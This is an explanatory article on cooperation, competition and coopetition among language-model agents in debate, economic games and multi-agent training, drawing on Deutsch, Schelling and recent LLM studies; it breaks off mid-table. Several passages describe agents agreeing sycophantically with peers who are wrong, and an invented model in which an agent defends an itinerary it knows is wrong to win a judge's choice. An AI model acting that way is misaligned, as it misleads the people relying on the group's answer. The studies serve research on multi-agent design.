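# Cooperation, Competition and Coopetition between Language-Model Agents in Debate and Shared Tasks

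## What the three modes are

Cooperation, competition and coopetition are three ways the goals of agents working on one task can be related. Agents cooperate when they succeed or fail together. They compete when one agent's gain is wholly or partly another's loss. In coopetition, agents share some goals and compete over others within the same task or relationship. Psychologists, economists and business writers developed these ideas to describe people, firms and states, and AI developers now apply them to groups of language models.

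A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more text. An agent here is a language model with a goal, a context (its instructions and whatever else it can read) and the ability to send messages or take actions. Agents usually discuss a question in rounds. In each round, every agent reads the earlier messages and writes a new one. Many systems add a judge, which is a model or person that reads the discussion and makes a decision or comments on it without taking part.

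The three modes differ only in how the agents earn credit. The question, the models and the judge stay the same. Suppose a family asks two agents for the cheapest way to fly from Manchester to Lisbon, and a judge picks the itinerary that the family will book. In the cooperative mode, both agents earn credit if the booked itinerary is the cheapest, no matter which of them found it. In the competitive mode, all the credit goes to the agent whose itinerary the judge picks. In the mixed mode, both agents earn some credit if the booked itinerary is the cheapest, and the agent that proposed it earns a bonus.

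### Where the definitions come from

The practice of defining the modes by how goals depend on one another comes mainly from the American psychologist Morton Deutsch (1948), whose MIT doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Cooperation and Competition upon Group Process*, became two journal papers in 1949. Deutsch called cooperative goals "promotively interdependent", meaning that any one person can reach a goal, to some degree, only if all the others can reach theirs as well. Competitive goals are "contriently interdependent", meaning that one person's success leaves the others, to some degree, unable to succeed. The work grew out of a worry about war soon after the atomic bombing of Japan. In *A Personal Perspective on the Development of Social Psychology in the Twentieth Century*, Deutsch (1999) recalled wondering how the members of the new United Nations Security Council would deal with one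 another.

The thesis tested the theory on ten groups of five psychology students, who met for three hours a week over six weeks. Deutsch used the first week to match the groups into five pairs of similar quality, then tossed a coin to decide which group in each pair would cooperate. All five members of a cooperative group would get the same grade, which depended on how the group ranked against four others. In a competitive group, each member's grade depended on how their contribution compared with the other four members' contributions. The groups otherwise followed the same routine: first a puzzle, then a problem in human relations, and finally an informal lecture. Cooperative groups coordinated their efforts better, understood one another better, agreed more often, worked faster and turned out better work. Competitive groups showed more blocking, aggression and self-defence. The two kinds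 of group did not differ significantly in how much their members learned.

Ten groups is a small sample, and the results depended on the task. The two kinds of group behaved more alike in some respects on the puzzles, where a person can work alone and show that a solution is right. They differed more clearly on the human-relations problems, which depend on values.

The theory also explains the contrast. In *Ten Major Scientific Contributions that Promote a More Just, Peaceful, and Sustainable World*, the psychologist Peter Coleman (2018) lists three processes through which linked goals change behaviour. Substitutability means that other people's actions can fulfil one's own goal, inducibility is openness to their influence, and cathexis is one's attitude towards them. In the flight example, an agent in the cooperative mode has reason to stop searching once its partner has found the cheapest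 fare and to take the partner's suggestions seriously, while an agent that earns credit only for its own itinerary has no reason to do either.

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provided a sharper test. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980) classified games by how the players rank the possible outcomes. In a game of pure conflict, also called zero-sum, their rankings are exactly opposed. In a game of pure common interest, the rankings are identical, and the players win or lose together. All other games are "mixed-motive", meaning that the relation between the players is part partnership and part rivalry, not that a player is unsure what to want.

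Schelling took Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, on separate trains and out of contact, each deciding whether to get off at the next station, and gave them three sets of payoffs:

- If Moriarty wins a prize when they alight at the same station and Holmes wins it when they do not, the game is zero-sum.
- If both win whenever they alight at the same station, wherever it is, the game is one of pure coordination.
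- If both win by meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another, the game is mixed.

On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the outcomes of a pure conflict lie on a falling line, and those of a pure common-interest game lie on a rising line. A mixed game has at least one pair of outcomes that the players rank in opposite order and at least one pair that they rank in the same order.

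Coordination is difficult even for players with identical interests, because each must guess what the other expects. Small changes to the game can also make either pure case mixed. Schelling noted that conflict enters a common-interest game if one partner can threaten to spoil the result unless the other compensates them. In a zero-sum game, the players have something to bargain over if one can threaten extra damage or offer compensation. For agents that can send each other free text, a new ability to threaten or compensate can therefore change the mode even when their original goals stay the same.

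According to the background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, Schelling turned attention from zero-sum games such as chess to games that mix cooperation and competition, because almost all decisions that involve several people contain both. The business word for this mixture came later, when Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff took it from Ray Noorda, the founder of the software company Novell, as the title of their book *Co-opetition*. They describe business as cooperation in creating a pie and competition in dividing it up, both at the same time. For instance, a newspaper in Columbia, South Carolina, used presses that stood idle on weekdays to print USA Today, its competitor for readers and advertisers.

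Agents can also cooperate within a group while competing with other groups. Members of each of Deutsch's cooperative groups worked together to outrank four other groups. Schelling described an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz in which two teams of three played a zero-sum game over a single telephone line that all six people could hear. Teammates had identical interests but could not coordinate without the other team listening. Anyone who labels a system's mode therefore has to specify which agents the label covers.

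### A formal taxonomy for language-model agents

Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, a survey of systems that combine several language models, carried the three terms over to AI and gave two of them formulas. They describe an agent by five things: a model m, an objective o, an environment e, an input x and an output y, where y = m(o, e, x). The system as a whole has a set of collective goals, O. In cooperation that set is the union of the agents' objectives:

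O = o₁ ∪ o₂ ∪ … ∪ oₙ

In competition it is a set of objectives no two of which are the same:

O = {oᵢ | oᵢ ≠ oⱼ for all i ≠ j}

In coopetition, agents collaborate on some tasks and compete on others. The main example is negotiation, in which agents value several items differently and trade concessions.

Both formulas misclassify some cases. Any collection of goals has a union, including the goals of two people playing noughts and crosses, so the first formula counts even these rivals as cooperating. The second treats goals that differ as goals that conflict. A researcher, a writer and a translator who produce an academic paper together have different objectives that don't conflict, and Tran and colleagues use such a team to illustrate cooperation. Conflict also often comes from wanting the same thing. May and Doob, whom Deutsch quotes, held that people compete when they strive for the same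 scarce goal. The wording in the survey's summary table is better than the formulas, because it says that competing agents put their own objectives first and that these "may conflict with others". The formulas lack the comparison of outcomes that Schelling's rankings provide.

Tran and colleagues also count mixture-of-experts models as coopetition, but the term fits them only as a metaphor. A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network with several specialised parts, called experts, and a gate that picks which experts process each input. The experts "compete" in the sense that the gate selects only some of them, but an expert has no objective of its own and gains nothing from being selected. It is also hardly an agent by the survey's own five-part definition.

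The survey also labels criticism inconsistently. In one system, one model attempts a task, a second rates the attempt and a third turns the rating into advice for the next try. The survey classifies this system as cooperation. It classifies LEGO as competition, although LEGO works similarly: an Explainer drafts an explanation of a cause and a Critic sends it back with feedback. In both systems one model criticizes another's work to improve it, so both are cooperative by Deutsch's test.

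The survey's more useful idea is that a mode describes a channel between particular agents, so one system can contain several modes. In a debate before a judge, Tran and colleagues label the channel between the two debaters competitive and the channels between the debaters and the judge cooperative. The first label is right, but the second is right only for a debater with the correct answer, who succeeds when the judge does. A debater with the wrong answer succeeds only if the judge errs, so their goals conflict even if they communicate politely.

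### Incentive, instruction and behaviour

Some of this confusion arises because researchers use "mode" for three things. The first is the incentive, or what each agent gains or loses under the rules. The second is the instruction, or the text directing an agent to help, win or attack. The third is the behaviour that an observer finds in the transcript.

In the 1948 experiment, the instructions, incentives and behaviour were aligned. The instructions described a grading rule, the grades mattered to the students, and observers could treat the behaviour they recorded as the outcome. With language models, the three can easily diverge. The survey describes a simulation in which two agents manage rival restaurants that draw on the same 50 customers. Each customer who eats at one restaurant is lost to the other that day, however the prompt is worded, so the incentive to compete is built into the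 simulation. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the competition consists of a few sentences in the prompt given to agents in a group discussion. The prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser "will be removed from the platform", but it also made completing the task the first priority.

Unlike a student who is told about a grade, a language model that answers a single prompt may never receive the reward or penalty the prompt announces. Such an experiment therefore measures how the model responds to a description of rivalry. This is useful to know because developers routinely steer agents with descriptions, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what agents would do if training had rewarded them for winning.

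Behaviour is the least reliable guide to the other two. An agent can write courteous messages while trying to take the whole reward, or harsh ones while working toward a shared goal. Behaviour can also change the relation. Coleman reports Deutsch's "crude law of social relations", which holds that the typical effects of a type of relationship also tend to bring it about. Trust and openness lead to cooperation, and suspicion and threats lead to competition. The evidence for this comes from people. If it carries over to language models, a group that starts under a cooperative rule could drift toward competition after one hostile message, since every later message responds to a history that includes it.

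### Partners who argue and rivals who agree

People can cooperate and still disagree. Observers in the 1948 experiment counted agreement as an outcome rather than assuming that cooperative groups would agree. As Coleman retells it, conflict arose in both kinds of group, but the students handled it differently. Members of competitive groups tended to see a dispute as a fight to win and became defensive, while members of cooperative groups tended to see it as a joint problem that stood between them and their grade.

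Deutsch had seen partners argue while trying to understand the same thing. The psychologist Kurt Lewin, who founded the MIT research centre where Deutsch developed his thesis, ran seminars in which, by Deutsch's account, lively controversy was normal. Two faculty members, Leon Festinger and Ronald Lippitt, had the most heated exchanges. Lewin watched with a smile and usually offered a view at the end that reconciled their positions.

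Competing agents may also agree. In the flight example, two agents competing for the judge's choice will both name the best itinerary if both find it and the judge checks prices, because neither gains by naming a worse one. An observer therefore cannot tell which mode a group is in just by counting agreements and disagreements. The observer also needs to know what each agent stood to gain by conceding.

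### How much winning counts

Between pure cooperation and pure competition lies a matter of degree, and a formula can express it. Ma and colleagues write the reward of agent i in round t as a weighted sum:

Rᵢ = λ₁ · Goal_task(zᵢ) + λ₂ · Goal_comp(zᵢ, Z)

Here zᵢ is the agent's own proposal and Z is the set of all proposals in that round. The first term rewards a good answer, and the second rewards success against the other agents. Both weights lie between 0 and 1. When λ₂ is zero, the formula describes ordinary multi-agent debate, in which agents answer, read each other's answers, and revise or defend their own over several rounds. A positive λ₂ gives the agents a reason to outdo one another.

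The weights are a conceptual aid, since the researchers set no numbers and used the prompt to push λ₂ up. The formula's task term depends only on the agent's own proposal, so when λ₂ is zero, one agent's reward has no connection with another's. The agents are then working side by side, but not yet cooperating in the sense of having goals that depend on one another. To represent a shared goal, the formula would need a term for the group's final answer.

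A small invented model, which appears in none of these works, includes such a term and shows what the weight does to a single decision. Let T be 1 if the group's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let a win be 1 for the agent whose proposal the judge adopts and 0 for the other. The competition weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much an agent's objective counts beating the other relative to solving the task. Each of two agents then earns

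u = (1 − w) · T + w · (own win − rival's win)

At w = 0 the two agents have a pure common interest, and at w = 1 their earnings always add up to zero. Any value in between gives a mixed-motive game, in which both agents do better if the answer is right, whoever wins, and each does better if it wins, whether or not the answer is right.

If one agent discovers that its itinerary to Lisbon leaves out the baggage fee and that its rival's is the cheapest, it can admit this or try to persuade the judge that its own is still cheapest.

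| The agent's choice | T | Own win | Rival's win | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w |
| Defend successfully | 0 | 1 | 0 | w |

The agent scores higher by conceding when 1 − 2w is greater than w, that is, when w is below 1/3. At w = 0.2 it scores 0.6 by conceding and 0.2 by defending. At w = 0.4 it scores 0.2 by conceding and 0.4 by defending, so it defends and the family pays too much for its flights, even though the agent's objective still puts more weight on the task than on winning.

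The threshold for conceding depends on what winning means. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, whom Deutsch quotes, distinguished competition, in which other competitors are secondary to the goal, from rivalry, in which beating another person is the goal. If the agent earns credit for its own win and loses nothing when its rival wins, conceding yields 1 − w, defending still yields w, and the threshold rises to 1/2. Doubt about the rival's answer lowers the threshold. If that answer has a probability q of being right, the agent concedes only when w is below q/(2 + q), which is 1/5 when q is 1/2.

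A more accurate judge will reject more bad defences but will not change the threshold. An agent that defends its mistake and fails gets 1 − 2w, the same as if it had conceded at once, so it loses nothing by trying. The system would have to penalise the attempt to make conceding attractive at a higher w.

Sycophantic agreement, which means giving way to another agent for the sake of harmony and not because of its reasons, is a different fault. No value of w produces it in this model: an agent with the right answer earns 1 by holding to it, if the judge then adopts it, and −w by yielding to a rival who is wrong. To get sycophancy one has to add a weight s on agreement itself, with A equal to 1 if the agents end in agreement and 0 if they do not:

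u = (1 − w − s) · T + w · (own win − rival's win) + s · A

The agent with the right answer now earns 1 − s by holding out against a stubborn rival and s − w by giving in. With no competition weight, it gives in once s passes 1/2, and the group loses a correct answer even though the agents aren't competing. A competition weight of 0.2 raises that limit to 0.6. An agent that knows it is wrong is still willing to concede at this weight, because s cancels out of that comparison and the threshold stays at a competition weight of 1/3. On these assumptions, a small competition weight protects right answers, but a weight above 1/3 also protects wrong ones.

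Ma and colleagues score sycophancy separately from boasting, alarmist language and attacks on opponents, but they group all four as signs of excessive competition. Their definition of sycophancy covers undue deference or flattery towards the judge or peers, and they note that it sometimes serves as self-praise. Flattering a judge belongs under w when it is a way to win, but deferring to a peer who is wrong belongs under s because it lets that peer win.

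## Setting a mode by instruction, role or reward

A trained language model has no setting for the competition weight w or the agreement weight s, so developers influence both indirectly. They can add a sentence to the prompt, such as Ma and colleagues' warning that the loser will be removed, which changes what the agent reads about its goal. They can assign roles, so that two copies of one model start from different instructions. They can change the rules of the exchange, which determine what each agent has read before it answers. They can also change the model by training it on shared or opposed rewards.

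In the flight example, a developer could tell both agents to look for the cheapest fare together, assign one to criticize the other's itinerary, or make them take turns answering. The developer could also train them on thousands of past bookings and reward both whenever the family gets the cheapest flight.

### Personas in economic games

Economic games offer a simple test of a prompt, because cooperating in them means giving up some of one's own payoff. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) gave GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, descriptions of altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish characters to play. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player earns more by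 defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The model played the Dictator Game once and the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, against partners who behaved in different ways.

GPT-3.5 matched its choices to the characters to some extent, and did so better in the Dictator Game than in the repeated game. A dictator only has to choose a sum of money that suits the character, while a player in the repeated game also has to decide how a cooperative person would respond to a betrayal. There was some evidence that the cooperative character reciprocated cooperation, and a later version of the model showed signs of altruism.

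Phelps and Russell review two other early experiments in which agents' choices depended on the model and the wording. Horton gave GPT-3 models choices like keeping 600 units and giving 300, or keeping 500 and giving 700. Models told to care only about their own payoff tended to choose selfishly, but in older versions the instruction made no difference. Lorè and colleagues changed the setting but not the character. GPT-4 mostly followed the payoffs, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it cooperated as much as possible when the players were friends and as little as possible in three other settings, including one where two members of the same team competed for a promotion. A prompt can therefore put an agent into a mode without mentioning cooperation or competition.

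### How often to agree

Agents can be given roles such as peacemaker, troublemaker, critic or judge. In the debate system Multi-Persona, an "angel" agent answers a question, a "devil" agent is assigned to disagree, and a judge decides the final answer. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues found in *Should we be going MAD?* (2024) that with GPT-3.5 the final answers were worse on average than the angel's first answers, because the devil contradicted right answers as well as wrong ones.

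They kept the roles and added "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" to the devil's prompt. The devil can't track how often it has agreed across debates, since each one starts afresh, so the percentage works as a rough instruction about how readily to agree. Higher values of X produced more agreement in the first round.

On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, raising X improved Multi-Persona's accuracy by about 15%. The same sentence improved accuracy by about 5% in Society of Minds, where agents exchange answers as equals, and barely improved it in ChatEval. Smit and colleagues then set X to 90 on the full MedQA dataset of 1,273 exam questions, and Multi-Persona moved from last to first among the systems they compared. The 376 questions were part of MedQA, so the final test included the questions used to choose the setting.

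Strong disagreement worked better on a set of 50 counter-intuitive arithmetic problems, where the obvious answer tends to be wrong. A rough calculation shows why results on the two datasets could differ. GPT-3.5 alone answered about 60% of the MedQA questions correctly, and each question had four options. A devil that always contradicts this model and picks at random among the other three options is right only about 13% of the time (0.4 ÷ 3). On the arithmetic problems, which had two options, the model alone scored 50%. A devil that always contradicts it is therefore right half the time, so the judge has good reason to consider its answer.

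In the earlier model, the sentence raises s. It instructs the devil to agree sycophantically, because it gives the devil no reason to think the angel is right. It helped on MedQA because the devil's role, which it softened, was doing more harm. The best setting also depends on the model. The 90% setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. A developer who does not know whether the next question is counter-intuitive has no sure way to pick X.

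### Friendly and hostile committees

An agent can write "I agree" without changing its answer. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguished stated agreement from changed answers, using newer models and 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from international surveys. One is whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl.

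Committees of two or three members first answered each question independently, then replied to one another for four turns in pairs or five in threes. Some committees consisted of copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Others combined three OpenAI models, or combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba and Inkling from Thinking Machines. On each turn a member got one of three instructions:

- Friendly: look for common ground and concede when the other member has a good point.
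- Neutral: no instruction about tone.
- Hostile: stress-test each position and do not agree without a substantive reason.

The member then wrote a reply, labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and gave its current option and a paragraph stating its position. The other members saw only the reply.

Qian analysed the debates in five layers, starting with the agreement label. The table shows the percentage of replies in which members reported strong agreement.

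| Committee | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, same model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 |
| Two members, same family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 |
| Two members, different families | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 |
| Three members, same model | 96.3 | 92.4 | 14.0 |
| Three members, same family | 83.6 | 76.3 | 15.2 |
| Three members, different families | 70.7 | 64.7 | 9.5 |

The neutral results are close to the friendly ones, so these models were agreeable without encouragement. Hostile instructions rarely produced strong disagreement, which members reported in only 9 of 7,797 replies. Under these instructions, pairs of the same model reported partial agreement in 71.3% of replies, while pairs from different families reported partial disagreement in 43.7%.

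In the second layer, a Gemini model rated the replies without seeing the labels or the tone instructions, to check whether the labels fit the text. Its ratings matched the labels in 81.8–92.2% of cases, so tone changed what members wrote as well as the label they chose.

It changed few answers. In the third layer, members of two-member committees switched options in only 4.1–5.2% of turns. The switches clustered in turns where a member conceded. When a partner had partly disagreed and the member strongly agreed with that objection, the member switched every time in the committees built from OpenAI models and 55% of the time in the mixed ones. Each of these groups contained 20 turns or fewer, and Qian observed the concessions rather than assigning them, so the concessions may not have caused the switches.

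For the fourth layer, Qian read the probabilities that Qwen and Inkling assigned to each option, which is possible because anyone can download these models. Writing down an answer changed Qwen's probabilities far more than the debate did. Given only the question, Qwen assigned an average probability of 45.9% to the option it went on to choose. Once its own answer was part of the text, the figure was 93.0%. In later turns, the probability of the option it held rose only from 92.1% to 95.5%.

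Arguments had more effect on the reasons. Qian had the two models rate their own earlier position from 1 to 7 after reading either the partner's argument or neutral filler of similar length. Where both sides partly disagreed, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after an argument, while Inkling's was 6.97 after filler and 6.84 after an argument.

In the last layer, each member's first option matched the one it held at its final turn in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. Qian also secretly instructed one member of a mixed pair to oppose the other's central claim. The share of recipients who replied with partial disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share who changed their option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

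These results do not show that debate fails to improve answers, because the questions have no correct answer. When a member keeps its option, the data cannot show whether the objections were strong enough to justify changing it. In mathematics or medicine, an argument can expose an error that the other agent then recognises. The final comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of tone, since a single debate could mix friendly, neutral and hostile turns. Because members strongly agreed with most neutral messages, many of them probably had little to reconsider. Qian suggests, but did not test, giving members different information or tools, since agents with the same prompt and similar knowledge rarely tell each other anything new.

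### Goals and the order of speaking

Instructions had more effect on answers in debates about contested cases. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 dilemmas that had most divided commenters on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Pairs drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded, debated each dilemma for up to four rounds, stopping as soon as they agreed on who was to blame.

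The default prompt put the correct verdict first and warned against switching verdicts just to reach consensus. A consensus-seeking prompt gave agreement and correctness equal importance, and an adversarial prompt prioritized convincing the opponent. The table gives the percentage of dilemmas on which a pair never agreed.

| Pair | Default | Consensus-seeking | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 9.4 | 6.2 | 18.4 |
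| Claude and Gemini | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.4 |
| GPT and Gemini | 17.4 | 7.3 | 23.9 |

Models changed their verdicts more often under the consensus-seeking prompt and less often under the adversarial one. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that consensus did not become more common under the consensus-seeking prompt, but their own figures show that it did in two of the three pairs. The exception, Claude and Gemini, shows that changing verdicts more often does not guarantee agreement, since two agents can both change their verdicts and still disagree. Deleting the default goals had no effect on how often models changed their verdicts, so those goals seem to have described what the models did anyway.

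The rules of the exchange mattered at least as much. When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6–3.1% of dilemmas, against 28–41% for the other two models. But when GPT-4.1 answered after reading Claude's verdict, the two agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of dilemmas, compared with 66.1% when they answered independently and only about 40% when Claude answered second.

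In a statistical model fitted to the debates, the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose a verdict were 9.2 times as high when another agent had already given that verdict in the same round. The odds were 5.2 times as high for Gemini and 1.03 times as high, or practically no effect, for Claude.

GPT-4.1 was thus the model least likely to change a verdict it had already written, and the most likely to conform to other agents when it had not yet written one. This fits Qian's finding that models tend to stick to answers they have already stated, although the models and questions were different. A developer who wants independent opinions should collect them before the agents read one another's answers, whatever the prompt says about cooperation. These moral verdicts have no answer key, so the results measure agreement rather than accuracy.

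### Training on a shared reward

Reinforcement learning uses an actual reward rather than a description of one. A model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to cooperation with a method called MAGRPO, which gives every agent the same score for their joint work.

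For each task the agents produce a group of G joint attempts. MAGRPO compares the score R of attempt g with the group's average:

A_g = R_g − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) / G

Training makes every agent more likely to repeat its part in that attempt if A_g is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The average is 0.5, so the last attempt has an advantage of +0.5, and both agents get the credit even if one did nearly all the work. This is cooperation in Deutsch's sense, but the score doesn't measure what each agent contributed.

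The main test was programming. One 3-billion-parameter model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, and neither saw the other's code. They earned points for properly defined functions, valid syntax and passing tests, plus a bonus if the main function used the helper. The table shows the results on CoopHumanEval, which the researchers assembled from problems whose work can be divided.

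| System | Tests passed (%) |
|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model | 63.4 |
| The same model after training on the task | 66.7 |
| Untrained pair, working in parallel | 40.1 |
| Untrained pair, main agent reads the helper first | 55.2 |
| Untrained pair, one round of discussion | 41.9 |
| MAGRPO pair, one attempt | 71.2 |
| MAGRPO pair, second attempt after error reports | 75.0 |

Two models told they were partners did worse than one larger model. Discussion hardly helped, because each agent adapted to the other's previous draft, so the new drafts no longer fit together. Training the agents on their joint result removed most of these mismatches.

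The advantage depends on the task. HumanEval is an older set of 164 problems, many of which cannot be usefully divided. On it, the trained pair passed 61.6% of tests in one attempt, while the single untrained model passed 64.8%. The pair reached 68.4% when given error reports, which the single model did not get. The bonus also rewards using the helper even when the problem does not need one, so a high cooperation score partly reflects the researchers' choice of reward.

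### Training on opposed rewards

The rules of a zero-sum game determine the score, so nobody has to write test questions or grade answers. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this to train models through self-play, in which one model plays both sides. The games were noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker, and a simple negotiation. The winner gets 1, the loser −1, and both get 0 for a draw. The opponent improves whenever the model does, so the games stay difficult.

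Using one model for both sides creates a problem, because the sides may not be equal. The player who moves first at noughts and crosses has an advantage, and training should not mistake that advantage for skill. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the results for each game and role, and subtracts it from the result R:

A = R − b

If the first player's average is 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

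With it, the games improved performance on eight benchmarks in mathematics and other academic subjects that were not used in training. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without later fine-tuning, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score to 39.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a distilled DeepSeek model, which had already been fine-tuned, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play probably taught the base model some of the same things as ordinary fine-tuning.

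Reasoning seems to improve more when the opponent changes during training. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5% of them, but its reasoning improved less. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to exploit one opponent's weaknesses.

These benchmarks test a model working alone, so they don't measure whether competitive training makes it a more combative debate partner. SPIRAL also included no cooperative games for comparison, so the gains could come from practice against an improving copy of the model rather than from competition itself.

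### One game with three rewards

An earlier experiment kept the game the same and varied only the reward. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each item has a private value to each player, and both players score zero if they fail to agree. If the players' items are worth X and Y, their rewards are

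R₁ = X + λY and R₂ = Y + λX

At λ = 1, both players want the largest total, so the game is cooperative. At λ = 0, each player cares only about its own items but still needs a deal, so the game is mixed. At λ = −1, one player's reward is the negative of the other's, so the game is zero-sum.

GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself in each round of training. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average rewards, trained the model on them and repeated the process up to ten times.

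| Reward | Self-play score, before and after | Score with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Mixed (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

The two rows use different scales because the highest possible average in self-play is 15 in the cooperative game and 7.5 in the mixed one. Much of the improvement came from learning to finish the game. The model reached a valid agreement with itself in 6.8% of games before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Liao and colleagues found no sign that it had learned sophisticated bargaining, but the reward did affect the length of the agents' dialogues, which grew longer in the cooperative game and shorter in the mixed one.

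The gains from zero-sum training did not carry over to other partners. The model became better at reaching agreements with itself, but it often failed to reach them with people and did not improve against GPT-4. The payoffs explain part of this. If a deal gives one player 3, it gives the other −3, while no deal gives both 0. The losing player should refuse, so an uneven deal happens only when one player makes a mistake. Positive scores were so rare that the researchers kept some zero-score games that ended in a deal for training, which taught the model to agree even though it had no reason to in this game.

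This failure shows that a model can learn to deal with a copy of itself and little else. Zero-sum rewards can still be useful, since SPIRAL obtained good results with different games and a different training method. Models can also overfit to a format. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) reports this for models trained on a single pattern of exchange, and finds that training on several patterns, including debate, transfers better to new ones.

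## Cooperative discussion and sycophantic agreement

Agents can cooperate without any special training. A developer only has to show each agent what the others wrote and ask for a better answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the best-known procedure of this kind, which later researchers call Society of Minds. It works as follows:

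1. Several copies of a model answer a question separately.
2. Each copy reads the others' answers and reasoning.
3. Each copy writes a new answer, treating the others' as advice. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The group gives the answer its members have agreed on, or the most common one if they still differ.

The prompt promises no reward and names no winner, so the agents cooperate by instruction and not by incentive.

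One problem asked for the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent set up the wrong equation and answered 225. The other correctly calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and answered 595. After reading this, the first agent adopted the count of 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It accepted 595 a round later.

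Du and colleagues tested three copies of GPT-3.5 over two rounds of debate, with 100 questions in each test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 |
| One agent reviewing its own answer | 72.1 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| Three agents, majority vote | 69.0 | 81.0 | not tested |
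| Three agents, debate | 81.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 |

Debate clearly beat voting in arithmetic. In school mathematics the difference was four questions, which could be chance.

### How the same exchange helps and harms

Discussion can produce an answer that no agent gave at first, which a vote cannot do. Du and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard how long it takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute if a 20-minute restart 40% of the way through forces the download to start over. ChatGPT counted the 40 minutes before the restart but did not account for downloading the whole file again, and answered 120 minutes. Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's attempt, ChatGPT corrected its mistake and reached the right answer, 160.

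But nothing in the procedure checks an answer before it spreads. In the flight example, an agent that included the baggage fee might drop it after reading two itineraries that leave it out. Du and colleagues saw some groups settle on a wrong answer and confidently affirm it, and described the models as "agreeable". They found that prompts encouraging agents to trust their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

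Whether reading peers' answers helps an agent depends heavily on how many of them are right. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, showed an agent four peer answers at a time and used an answer key to control how many were right. The agent was right in 5.6% of cases when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

### Measuring disagreement collapse

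Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, set out to measure the agreeableness that Du and colleagues had noticed. They define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's job in the debate. A debater's job is to maintain an accurate position when others disagree, and a judge's is to assess the answers objectively.

At any point, a debate is in one of four states:

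- Positive agreement: all agents give the right answer.
- Negative agreement: all agents give the same wrong answer.
- Positive disagreement: the agents differ, and at least one is right.
- Negative disagreement: the agents differ, and all are wrong.

A disagreement collapses if the debate starts in positive disagreement and does not end in positive agreement. The disagreement collapse rate (DCR) is

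DCR = collapsed debates / debates that started in positive disagreement

Yao and colleagues ran Society of Minds for five rounds with groups of two or three agents, using Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The agents answered 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the full validation set of CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning. The table compares each group with the best of its models working alone. All figures are percentages.

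| Group | CommonsenseQA: alone | Debate | DCR | MMLU-Pro: alone | Debate | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 85.5 | 83.6 | 81.7 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
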